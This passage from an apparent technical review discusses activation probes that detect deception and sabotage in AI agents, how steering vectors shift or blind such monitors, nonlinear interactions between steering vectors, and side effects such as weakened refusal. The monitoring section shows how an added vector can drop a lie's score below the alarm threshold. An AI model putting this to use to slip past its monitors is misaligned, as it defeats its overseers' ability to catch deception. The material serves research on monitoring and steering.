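Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. The linear ensemble averages six linear probes, each of which reads one layer at one token near the end. The MLP ensemble reads the same activations but uses a small neural network for each layer. The axial probe is a small transformer that reads all six layers and every token of the last two turns. The EFC probe reads the same tokens and layers, and its score includes products of pairs of features. The table shows the percentage of side-task steps that each flagged in SHADE-Arena at a false-positive rate of 1%:

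| Agent | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | Axial | EFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

On Kimi K3, linear probes appear to do much worse than the axial and EFC probes, but those two also read far more activations. Only the two ensembles differ in linearity alone, and the non-linear one was better on three agents and worse on Nemotron-3 Ultra. Training may have further disadvantaged the linear probes, because their loss was still falling at the highest learning rate the team tried.

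A more flexible probe can fit more of the interactions that happen to hold in its training data, and some of these won't hold elsewhere. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.9985 on held-out transcripts from the training sources, while the single-layer linear probes averaged 0.969. But on sabotage, the linear ensemble caught 50% more steps than the axial probe.

Some of the linear probes' errors occur because the right threshold differs between datasets. With the threshold set on honest training transcripts, the axial and EFC probes flagged all of Kimi K3's politically motivated falsehoods, while the linear ensemble flagged only 17%. Yet all four kinds of probe ranked false answers above truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so a new threshold would have fixed most of the linear ensemble's misses.

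A probe can also use interactions deliberately. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) adds products of activation entries to a linear probe's weighted sum:

score = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + …

In the earlier worked example, the second coordinate of the activation is s·b and the third is t·a·b. Since b² = 1, their product is s·t·a, which has the right sign in both contexts. A probe that uses this product therefore gets a second source of evidence about a from the interaction that caused the linear probe's errors. But it can learn to do this only if b varies in training, because when b is constant the product is just the third coordinate times a constant. An activation with 4,096 entries also has about 8.4 million distinct pairwise products, so a probe that can use all of them could easily overfit.

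### Monitoring a model that someone is steering

Monitoring and steering are increasingly used together. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token as the model generates it, so that a system can steer the model towards a safe response when the score rises. The monitor must then still work on activations that the steering has changed.

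If the probe reads the layer where the steering vector v is added, its new score is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + αw·v

Adding a steering vector v with strength α to the activation that a linear monitor reads shifts the monitor's score by exactly αw·v, where w is the monitor's weight vector. The shift is the same regardless of the text or what the model does next. Suppose the alarm threshold is 3, w·v is −0.5 and α is 8. Every score drops by 4, so a lie that scored 5 now scores 1 and raises no alarm. If v is perpendicular to w, the score doesn't change, even if the steering makes the model lie.

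A drop in a probe's score after steering is therefore no evidence that the steering worked. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along the direction of a hallucination probe, at six strengths. This necessarily changes the probe's score, but it corrected no hallucinations in any of the 42 settings. Jayabahu's mixed-trained probe read the secret bit perfectly, but adding its direction made the reward-trained Gemma answer truthfully in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models admit that a hint had influenced them, and found that the effect of steering was unrelated to the probe's AUROC across four kinds of hint.

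Steering can even lower a monitor's deception score while the model fabricates more. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) subtracted a direction for spontaneous deception from a model's activations and had a judge rate how much the model fabricated. A small dose lowered the average rating from 6.2 to 2.3, but doubling the dose raised it to 20.4, and tripling it raised it to 35.8. A linear probe along the same direction would have given a lower deception score with each increase in dose. Random directions at the largest dose gave ratings of 3.1 to 11.8. The text became less coherent at the largest dose, which might explain some of the rise, but it remained almost fully coherent at the middle dose.

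The shift is easy to remove. A developer who knows α and v can subtract αw·v, or read the activation just before adding the vector. If the steering acts at only one layer, this gives exactly the score that the unsteered model would get on the same text. Taking the difference between the log-odds for "Yes." and "No." replies also cancels the shift, because steering adds the same amount to both. If the vector's length depends on the activation's length, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), each token's score moves by a different amount, so even the ranking can change.

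None of these corrections shows whether the model behaves better. Testing this requires examining the model's output under the same steering. *The Model's Tell* (2026) does this in a study of prompt leaks, using the same steering strengths for the probe's scores and the generated responses.

### Testing on held-out combinations

Developers usually test a monitor on a random sample of held-out examples, which covers only combinations of behaviour and context that also occur in training. To find interactions, they can cross the behaviour with several context factors and hold out whole combinations from training. For a lie detector, the factors might be whether the instructions call for honesty, whether the model is chatting or acting as an agent, whether the context is long, whether the model is playing a role, and whether someone is steering it. The training data could include long contexts,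 agents and role-play, but never all three together.

Each held-out combination needs both honest and deceptive examples so that the developer can compute an AUROC within it. The developer should also fix the threshold on the training combinations and report its false-alarm and miss rates on each held-out one. If only the false-alarm rate changes, a new threshold may be enough, but a drop in AUROC calls for different training data or a different probe. An average over combinations isn't enough, because one group of users could receive nearly all the false alarms.

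By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) independent harmless cases to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most p with 95% confidence. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. The five yes/no factors above give 32 contexts, so a separate threshold for each context at 1% would take about 9,600 harmless cases. That is a lot of data, but *Telling FIBS* used many more transcripts for training.

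When the test finds a weak spot, adding the missing combination to the training data can work very well. One of Kramár and colleagues' non-linear probes missed 88% of long attacks after training on short prompts, but 1.3% when the training included long prompts too, although that training cost 22 times as much. Collecting data from more sources may help less than expected. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, with the number of transcripts fixed at 15,000 or more, the number of sources changed the AUROC for sabotage by at most 0.015. Most of their sources already pair both honest and deceptive answers with both honest and deceptive replies, which may matter more than the variety of sources.

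Examples are hardest to collect for the combinations in which a model lies without being told to. Developers can train a model to have a hidden goal that they know about, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, but they can't be sure that a model that became deceptive on its own would represent its lies in the same way.

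## How an added vector changes on its way to the output

A developer can calculate in advance how much adding a steering vector will shift the score of a linear monitor at the same layer. The effect on the model's output is harder to predict because the later attention and feed-forward blocks are non-linear and can make two added vectors interact.

### The cross term

Let f be one output of the model, such as the logit of a token, as a function of the activation h at the steering layer. If a developer adds vectors u and v with coefficients α and β, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

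f(h + αu + βv) ≈ f(h) + α g·u + β g·v + ½α² uᵀHu + ½β² vᵀHv + αβ uᵀHv

The gradient g measures how fast f changes with each entry of h. The matrix H contains the second derivatives, which measure how those rates change as h changes. Only the last term contains both vectors. The terms with uᵀHu and vᵀHv make each vector's own effect nonlinear in its coefficient, but they also appear when the developer adds that vector alone. They therefore cancel out of the interaction term, leaving αβ·uᵀHv.

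Suppose g·u and g·v are both 1, uᵀHv is −0.1, and the other second-order terms are zero. With both coefficients at 1, each vector alone raises the logit by 1, and the two together raise it by 1.9, 5% less than the sum. With both at 4, each alone raises it by 4, and the two together raise it by 6.4, 20% less than the sum. The effects of two vectors can therefore add almost perfectly at low strengths even if the vectors interact strongly at higher ones.

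The expansion is reliable only near h, but steering often moves the activation far from h. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that holds at any distance. The paper is about activation patching, in which researchers replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its output on another prompt. Applied to steering, its result shows that the interaction equals αβ·uᵀH̄v, where H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram with corners h, h + αu, h + βv and h + αu + βv. The interaction therefore can't exceed the largest curvature in that region times the lengths of the two additions. It is zero if the later layers act as a linear function there.

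When the outputs of six attention heads in GPT-2 small were moved gradually towards their values on another prompt, each head's interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. A product behaves the same way when one factor grows and the other stays fixed.

Curvature also depends heavily on direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* estimates H for the loss on a token that signals the target behaviour, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

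Because curvature is so uneven, making two steering vectors perpendicular does not necessarily remove their interaction. Suppose H has a curvature of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors u = (0.71, 0.71) and v = (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but their interaction, uᵀHv, is about 50. It would be zero if the curvature were the same along both axes.

Only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay along the 15 directions of highest curvature. Subtracting this part hardly changed the vector (the cosine between the old and new vectors was above 0.974), but it lowered the upper limit on the vector's curvature by a median factor of 4. The subtraction should also lower the limit on the vector's interactions with any other vector, by the formula above.

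### Normalisation, attention and neurons

Normalisation is the simplest source of interactions. Before each block, a typical transformer rescales a copy of the activation to a standard length, which the block takes as input. Suppose h = (3, 0, 0) and the standard length is 1. Adding u = (0, 3, 0) gives (3, 3, 0), whose second entry is 0.707 after normalisation. Adding v = (0, 0, 3) as well lowers that entry to 0.577, an 18% loss, even though v's own second entry is zero. If u and v had length 0.3 instead of 3, the loss would be only 0.5%.

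The loss is larger if v points along the existing activation. If v is (3, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 3), the second entry falls from 0.707 to 0.447, a loss of 37%, and with additions of 0.3 the loss is still 9%. The difference comes from the cross term, which for this entry is zero at h when v is perpendicular to h. The interaction in the perpendicular case therefore comes only from higher-order terms, which shrink faster as the additions get smaller.

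Normalisation also weakens the prompt's contribution. In the first example, the entry for h falls from 1 to 0.707 and then to 0.577. The residual stream still contains all of h, u and v, but later blocks read each of them at reduced strength.

Steering vectors can also interact because tokens compete for attention, the same competition that probably explains faint XORs of unrelated features. Each attention head scores the tokens it can read and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If three tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.33. A vector that raises the first token's score by 2 raises its weight to 0.79. If another vector also raises the second token's score by 2, the first token's weight drops to 0.47. Two vectors can also interact within a single score, because each score is the product of a query from the current token and a key from the token it reads. If u changes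 the query and v changes the key, the score contains a term proportional to αβ.

Neurons in the feed-forward blocks have a flat range in which they output almost nothing. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and the input is −3. If two vectors each raise the input by 2, either one alone leaves the output at zero, but both together bring it to 1. If the input starts at 3 and each vector lowers it by 2, either one alone lowers the output by 2, but both together lower it by only 3, because the output can't fall below zero.

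### Plateaus

Across many layers, such effects can add up to a response that is flat at first and then changes abruptly. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found this pattern in GPT-2, and researchers now call the flat areas activation plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied it in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations after the first layer, A and B, at the last tokens of two prompts. They replaced A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t from 0 to 1 and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

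Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on another. When the prompts ended in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the prompts differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the output changed almost evenly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and in models with more training, and untrained networks responded almost linearly. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

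If a model has plateaus, the joint effect of two added vectors depends on whether they cross a plateau's edge, separately or together. Two vectors that don't cross it separately may have almost no effect alone but a large effect together. If one vector already crosses the edge, adding a second in a similar direction may change little. Inside a plateau, the effects add up well, but mainly because both are close to zero.

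Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers measure the output. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested KL divergence, a common measure of how much the next-token probabilities have changed. Its curve was step-shaped even when they changed the activation just before the model converts it into logits, where no layers remain to create a plateau. Distances between activations, which Janiak and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

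### Error correction for concept directions

Plateaus may be a form of error correction. A network that computes with concepts in superposition has to suppress the small false readings that superposition causes while still responding to the concepts that are present. It should therefore respond more to a push along one concept direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. At layer 2, they rotated the last token's activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant so that only its direction changed. They measured the response near the end of the model and found the angle at which it crossed a threshold, for each of two directions alone and for mixtures of the two. They then fitted an exponent p to the points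 where the mixtures crossed it:

x^p + y^p = 1

Here x and y are the sizes of the push along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push in that direction that would cross the threshold on its own. If p is 2, the pure directions have no special status compared with their mixtures. If p is very large, each direction has its own independent threshold.

The exponent averaged 2.42 for difference-of-means directions, which stood for concepts such as gender, wealth, and natural or programming languages. It averaged 2.28 for sparse-autoencoder vectors and 2.21 for directions that an algorithm chose for their large effect on later layers. Three kinds of control direction, including differences between randomly paired activations, averaged 2.03 to 2.05. The exponent for difference-of-means directions stayed above 2 in all six models tested, and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated these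 directions towards random ones.

The difference between concept vectors and random vectors is consistent but modest. With pushes of equal relative size, two directions cross the threshold together when each push reaches 2^(−1/p) of the size it would need alone. This is 75% for concept vectors (p = 2.42) and 71% for random vectors (p = 2.03). It would be 50% if the pushes simply summed and 100% if the thresholds were independent. Two concept vectors that would each stay on the plateau alone can therefore leave it when added together, almost as easily as two random vectors can.

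The true effect may be larger, because the researchers don't know the model's real concept vectors. In a toy network with known concept vectors, p was 3 to 3.4 along those vectors but only 2.3 to 2.6 along test directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. They also acknowledge that plateaus might not come from error correction. For example, later layers might pull any unusual activation back towards the normal range.

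### Do artificial sums behave like real activations?

If every combination of concept vectors formed a normal activation, a model should respond to artificial sums as it does to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with vectors from a sparse autoencoder. They made "baseline" sums by replacing each vector in a real activation's sum with another that is active about equally often. For "structured" sums, they also matched the cosines between the strongest vector and the others to those in the real activation.

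They then pushed real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 for real targets, 43 for structured sums, 50 for baseline sums and 52 for random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They also compared the full distribution of steps for each other kind of target with the distribution for real targets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. It was 0.11 for structured sums, 0.28 for baseline sums and 0.45 for random points.

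Much of the structured sums' advantage came from being closer to the starting points. When each step instead covered a fixed fraction of the distance to the target, the statistic was 0.22 for structured sums, 0.27 for baseline sums and 0.62 for random points. Sums of randomly chosen dictionary vectors did slightly better than both structured and baseline sums, at 0.19. The model clearly responds differently to sums of dictionary vectors than to random points, but this test gives little evidence that matching the vectors' cosines helps.

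A second test started from the artificial sums and pushed them towards random points. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Structured sums and random points had plateaus of about the same width, and baseline sums had narrower ones. Errors in the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions explained little of these differences in width.

These results come from one layer of a small 2019 model. They are evidence against the idea that any mixture of dictionary vectors makes a normal activation. Real activations could still be sums of dictionary vectors, because real text restricts which concepts occur together and how strongly. Like the mixtures, a steered activation is partly artificial. If steering moves it off its plateau, the model may be more sensitive to a second vector than it was to the first.

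### How large the interactions are

Within a single prompt, additive models can predict the effects of removing concepts very well. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) removed different subsets of the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder vectors in an activation and measured behaviours such as choosing the correct verb form. For each prompt, the paper fitted an additive model to 256 subsets and tested the model on 128 others. The typical error was above zero in all 57 combinations of language model, layer and behaviour, but often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the additive model left a median of 2.2% of the variance unexplained.

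Dividing the same total contribution among randomly rotated vectors in the same subspace raised the unexplained share to 12.0%. Additivity therefore depends on the choice of vectors, and sparse autoencoders find relatively good ones. Halving the removed contributions lowered the unexplained share in eight of nine settings, as expected from the cross term.

Adding terms for pairs of vectors improved the predicted ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 settings tested, but the average correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996. Steering was much less additive. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the additive model's ranking of combined steering directions had a correlation of 0.587 with the measured ranking, and pair terms raised this to 0.779.

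Removing whole groups of attention heads can also look additive. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat tokens from earlier in the prompt. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. In Llama 3.1 8B, they set the outputs of three groups of heads to zero in different combinations and measured how much this raised the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. An additive regression on the three groups had an R² of 0.572, and adding all interaction terms raised it only to 0.578. R² rose similarly little in Mistral 7B (0.523 to 0.528) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.553 to 0.560).

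Despite these R² values, the groups interact substantially. In the regression with interaction terms for Llama, the separate effects of the three groups are 2.49, 0.74 and 0.89 logits, which sum to 4.11. The fitted effect of removing all three is 5.12, so someone who measured only the separate effects and added them would underestimate the joint effect by about a fifth. Adding interaction terms barely changes R² because the remaining 42% of the variance lies between cases with the same groups removed, which no interaction term can explain. The additive regression also absorbs part of the interactions into its three coefficients, and it reproduces the fitted effect of every combination to within about 0.3 logits.

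Effects measured separately can be much more misleading than that. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied a task in which GPT-2 small must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt about other people lowered the right name's logit advantage by 4.75, and replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68, less than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction was about −2.5. The 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but favour the wrong name when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

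One likely reason for the contrast is that Zheng and Shi selected all their heads for reducing entrainment, whereas the 118 heads in GPT-2 were simply the rest of the model's heads. The size of the change matters too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from a normal run, then by the effect of restoring each one in an altered run. Without interactions, the two rankings would be the same. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on a task where the two prompts differed by one word, but only 0.51 on the names task.

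### Steering far beyond natural changes

Steering vectors can be much larger than the changes that occur naturally in a model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* To construct a case in which a model clearly computes from an edited value, they first trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then flipped one bit of the state inside the activation and left the written token unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces.

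Ordinary steering gave different results. The researchers steered with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested changing present tense to past tense in Qwen2.5 7B and translating English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained ten examples with shuffled answers, and the researchers measured how far steering restored the right answer. A score of 1 means that steering produced the same gain as replacing the last token's activation at every remaining layer with the corresponding activation from a prompt with correct examples.

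The steering vectors scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled examples. Scaled down to that length, they scored only 0.007 and 0.017. Inserting the real activation from the correct prompt at the steering layer alone also had almost no effect, so the steering didn't work by recreating the activation the model normally has there.

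The tiny effects at natural length are consistent with a linear response. If the effect were proportional to length, the expected scores would be 0.544/77 = 0.007 in Qwen and 0.824/26 = 0.032 in Llama, both within the measured margins of error. A supplementary test gave tentative evidence of non-linearity. The researchers removed the part of each vector that accounts for its first-order effect, and the vectors still scored 0.55 and 0.80. But they treat the test as inconclusive because rounding errors of about 0.01% in matching a control vector's length exceeded the tolerance they had set in advance.

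To find out whether direction matters at this scale, they also added other vectors of the same length:

| Added vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Difference between correct and shuffled activations for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
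| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked at least as well, which we wouldn't expect if the model responded to each vector according to its concept. The vector's length alone doesn't explain Qwen's response, because the random direction had a much weaker effect. For each model, Shih and colleagues chose one setting where steering worked well, so the results don't show how common either pattern is.

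They also tested how long the model depends on the added vector. In 14 cases across four tasks, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until blocks 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama to subtract it. The early layers therefore don't seem to convert the vector into a change that remains after the vector is removed. If so, adding two vectors at different layers wouldn't prevent them from interacting, because the first would still be in the residual stream when the developer added the second.

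### From logits to measured behaviour

Even if two vectors' effects on the logits add exactly, converting logits to probabilities can make the vectors seem to interfere with or reinforce each other, depending on the starting probability. In the earlier refusal example, which started at 50%, the second push of +2 logits added only 10 percentage points (from 88% to 98%). From a starting rate of 1.8%, the same two pushes raise the refusal rate to 12% and then 50%, so the second adds 38 points.

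Theoretical work supports using log-odds when steering is weak. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular concept vectors, and derives that adding m times a concept's vector shifts that concept's log-odds in proportion to m. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which steering multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here M(z) reflects how strongly the token goes with the concept. When two vectors are added in such a model, their factors multiply, so their effects on the logits add.

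For stronger steering, *Why Steering Works* (2026) fits the log-odds of a preferred answer with

log-odds = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b

Here m is the steering coefficient, and a, b and c are constants. The factor D(m) is close to 1 when m is small and falls as steering moves the activation away from the activations the model normally produces. The log-odds therefore change almost linearly with m at first, but the effect can collapse when m is large. If D depends on the total displacement, adding a second vector will weaken the effect of the first even when the two concepts are unrelated.

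Log-odds can also fail to add when more than two answers are possible. Suppose three tokens are equally likely, one vector raises the second token's logit by 2, and another raises the third's by 2. Either vector alone lowers the first token's log-odds against the other two from −0.69 to −2.13. Both together lower them to −2.69, but if the effects added, the result would be −3.56. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the difference between the logits of two specific answers, as Zheng and Shi did, because the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1 cancels out.

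## What steering one behaviour does to the others

The layers after the steering point turn an added vector into changes across the whole output, so steering for one behaviour can unintentionally change others. A model steered to be concise might ask fewer clarifying questions or give fewer warnings. Researchers had mostly looked for these side effects in a few behaviours at a time. For example, the 2025 benchmark *SteeringControl* steers for three safety-related behaviours.

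### The cross-effect matrix

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects much more broadly. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours, from writing unit tests to showing empathy and refusing risky requests, using about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour. They then steered three open-weight models. The number of vectors that each reliably changed the behaviour it was built for in the intended direction was 52 in Gemma 3 4B, 52 in Gemma 3 12B and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B. They steered with only these vectors but measured their effects on all 67 behaviours.

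A behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear, so the 96 test prompts came from six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, the team found the widest range of steering coefficients at which the text didn't degenerate, then generated four responses to every prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. Each steered model produced about 128,000 responses. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored each response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

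For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score of behaviour j as the coefficient of vector i varied. The average slope over all prompts is M(i, j), one entry of what they call the cross-effect matrix. Some vectors tolerate stronger steering than others, so the team multiplied each slope by the width w(i) of the vector's range:

Δ(i, j) = w(i)·M(i, j)

If the coefficient runs from −0.04 to 0.04 and the slope is 3, Δ is 0.08 × 3 = 0.24 points. This is the difference between steering fully away from a behaviour and steering fully towards it. The change from no steering to either extreme is half as large, 0.12 points.

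Side effects were common. After correction for the number of tests, 33% of the pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen2.5 7B showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were far larger. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised "initiative" (offering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points.

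A second judge from another model family ranked the responses very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a human rater was weaker. One of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the rank correlation reached the team's target of 0.70 for only four. Some scores may therefore not measure exactly the behaviour they are named after.

### Fuller answers and shorter ones

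A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Each vector has one number a(i), each measured behaviour has one number b(j), and the vector's side effect on that behaviour is the product of the two. The vector's number mostly reflects how much it lengthens the response. Vectors at one end of the range make the model add more examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions, while vectors at the other end make it terse.

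To test whether the pattern came from the judge giving longer responses higher scores, Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicts in unsteered text. The pattern remained just as dominant. In unsteered responses, the strongest shared pattern accounts for only 9% to 10% of the variance in the 67 scores, so the scores don't all measure the same thing.

The pattern may come partly from overlap between the vectors rather than interaction between them. The vectors were made from prompts, and prompts that call for thoroughness or examples probably also call for more text, so many of the vectors may share an elaboration component.

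The largest effects contribute most to the variance, though. Between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the pattern, and at least 80% keep their sign when the pattern is removed. In the two Gemma models, the pattern accounts for less than half of the squared size of the effects on core safety behaviours. Controlling for response length would therefore leave many side effects in place, including some that matter for safety.

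### When A raises B but B lowers A

Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, even though steering towards the second reduces the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% have opposite signs like this. This is unlikely to be noise, because when the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, 95% to 100% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

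This asymmetry may look like evidence against linear models of steering, but it isn't. Suppose the later layers carry an added vector v forward by a fixed matrix W, and a set of weights r determines how much the result changes a behaviour. The effect of vector i on behaviour j is then

M(i, j) = r(j)·W·v(i)

Nothing here requires M(i, j) to equal M(j, i), because the steering vector and the readout for a behaviour can differ.

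For a small example, let W leave vectors unchanged. Behaviour A has steering vector (1, 0) and readout (1, −0.5), and behaviour B has steering vector (0, 1) and readout (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. A's vector also raises B by 0.5, while B's vector lowers A by 0.5. Adding both vectors changes A by 0.5 and B by 1.5, which are the sums of the separate effects. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0 and does not indicate either side effect.

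The elaboration axis alone could produce such signs. If the thoroughness vector lengthens responses, the uncertainty vector shortens them, and both behaviours are more common in long responses, then the thoroughness vector will raise uncertainty disclosure and the uncertainty vector will lower thoroughness.

Cosine similarity can't capture this asymmetry, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. On behaviours left out of the fit, the cosine between steering vectors explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects in the three models. The best of several refined versions, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, reached 23%. Asymmetry only partly explains these low figures. The part of the matrix of side effects that no symmetric measure can reproduce makes up 35% to 41% of its squared size, so a perfect symmetric measure could have explained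 much more than 23%.

### How far the straight lines reach

The responses to single vectors were close to linear. A test detected curvature in 12%, 20% and 23% of cases in the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and adding a quadratic term typically explained only another 6 to 8 percentage points of the variance. But the added vectors were often small. They were at most 6% as long as a typical activation in Gemma 3 4B and at most 10% in Gemma 3 12B. The maximum was 30% to 80% in Qwen2.5 7B, which also showed curvature most often.

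The effects are no longer linear over wider ranges of steering strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 personas, traits and styles with coefficients from 1 to 20. The target trait typically became stronger at first and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. The straight lines in the cross-effect matrix therefore support linearity only within the range chosen to keep the text fluent.

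Ong and colleagues always steered with one vector at a time, so their results don't show that the effects of two vectors add. The cross term of the second-order expansion never appears in their data, and it can be large even if the response to each vector alone is a straight line. Their matrix shows only that steering with one behaviour's vector can affect other behaviours.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

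The linear formula for M(i, j) also gives a way to predict side effects. Ong and colleagues estimate its parts without steering the model at all:

1. They collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses, record the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score every response.
2. For each behaviour, they train a linear probe r(j) that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
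3. They fit a matrix W, the propagation map, that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For a new steering vector v(i), they compute W·v(i) and apply each probe to the result. A positive number forecasts that steering will strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one that it will weaken it.

The team tested the method on behaviours whose side effects had not been used to fit it. For the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

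That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the sign of the plain cosine was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases that cosine itself flagged as largest. On matched cases, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The forecast's advantage is clearer when ranking all of a vector's side effects, where its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. The forecast also works for behaviours that have no working steering vector, because it needs only a probe for them.

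The forecast is much worse at finding the largest effects. Picking from a list of behaviours that move easily whatever the developer steers worked better. When the team picked five behaviours per vector from such a list, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. But compiling the list requires steering the model with many other vectors first.

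Most of the error comes from the probes rather than from W. Replacing W·v(i) with the actual change in activations under steering helped noticeably in only one of the three models, but refitting the readouts to the measured side effects of other vectors raised the rank correlation for a new vector to between 0.65 and 0.70. This suggests that side effects are roughly linear in the change in activations, but that the direction that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text poorly predicts how steering will change that behaviour.

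Fine-tuning can make a forecast of steering's side effects out of date. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that steering a fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B towards one behaviour also produced a second, which didn't appear in the same model without that fine-tuning. Each condition used only ten questions, but the result fits with another finding by Ong and colleagues, that the similarity of two behaviours' written definitions barely predicts their side effects. The couplings depend on the model and its training, so a developer would have to repeat the forecast for each new version.

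### Weakened refusal

Steering for a harmless trait can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found this effect in chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found it even for vectors meant only to control the output format. Other vectors have the opposite effect and make a model refuse even harmless requests.

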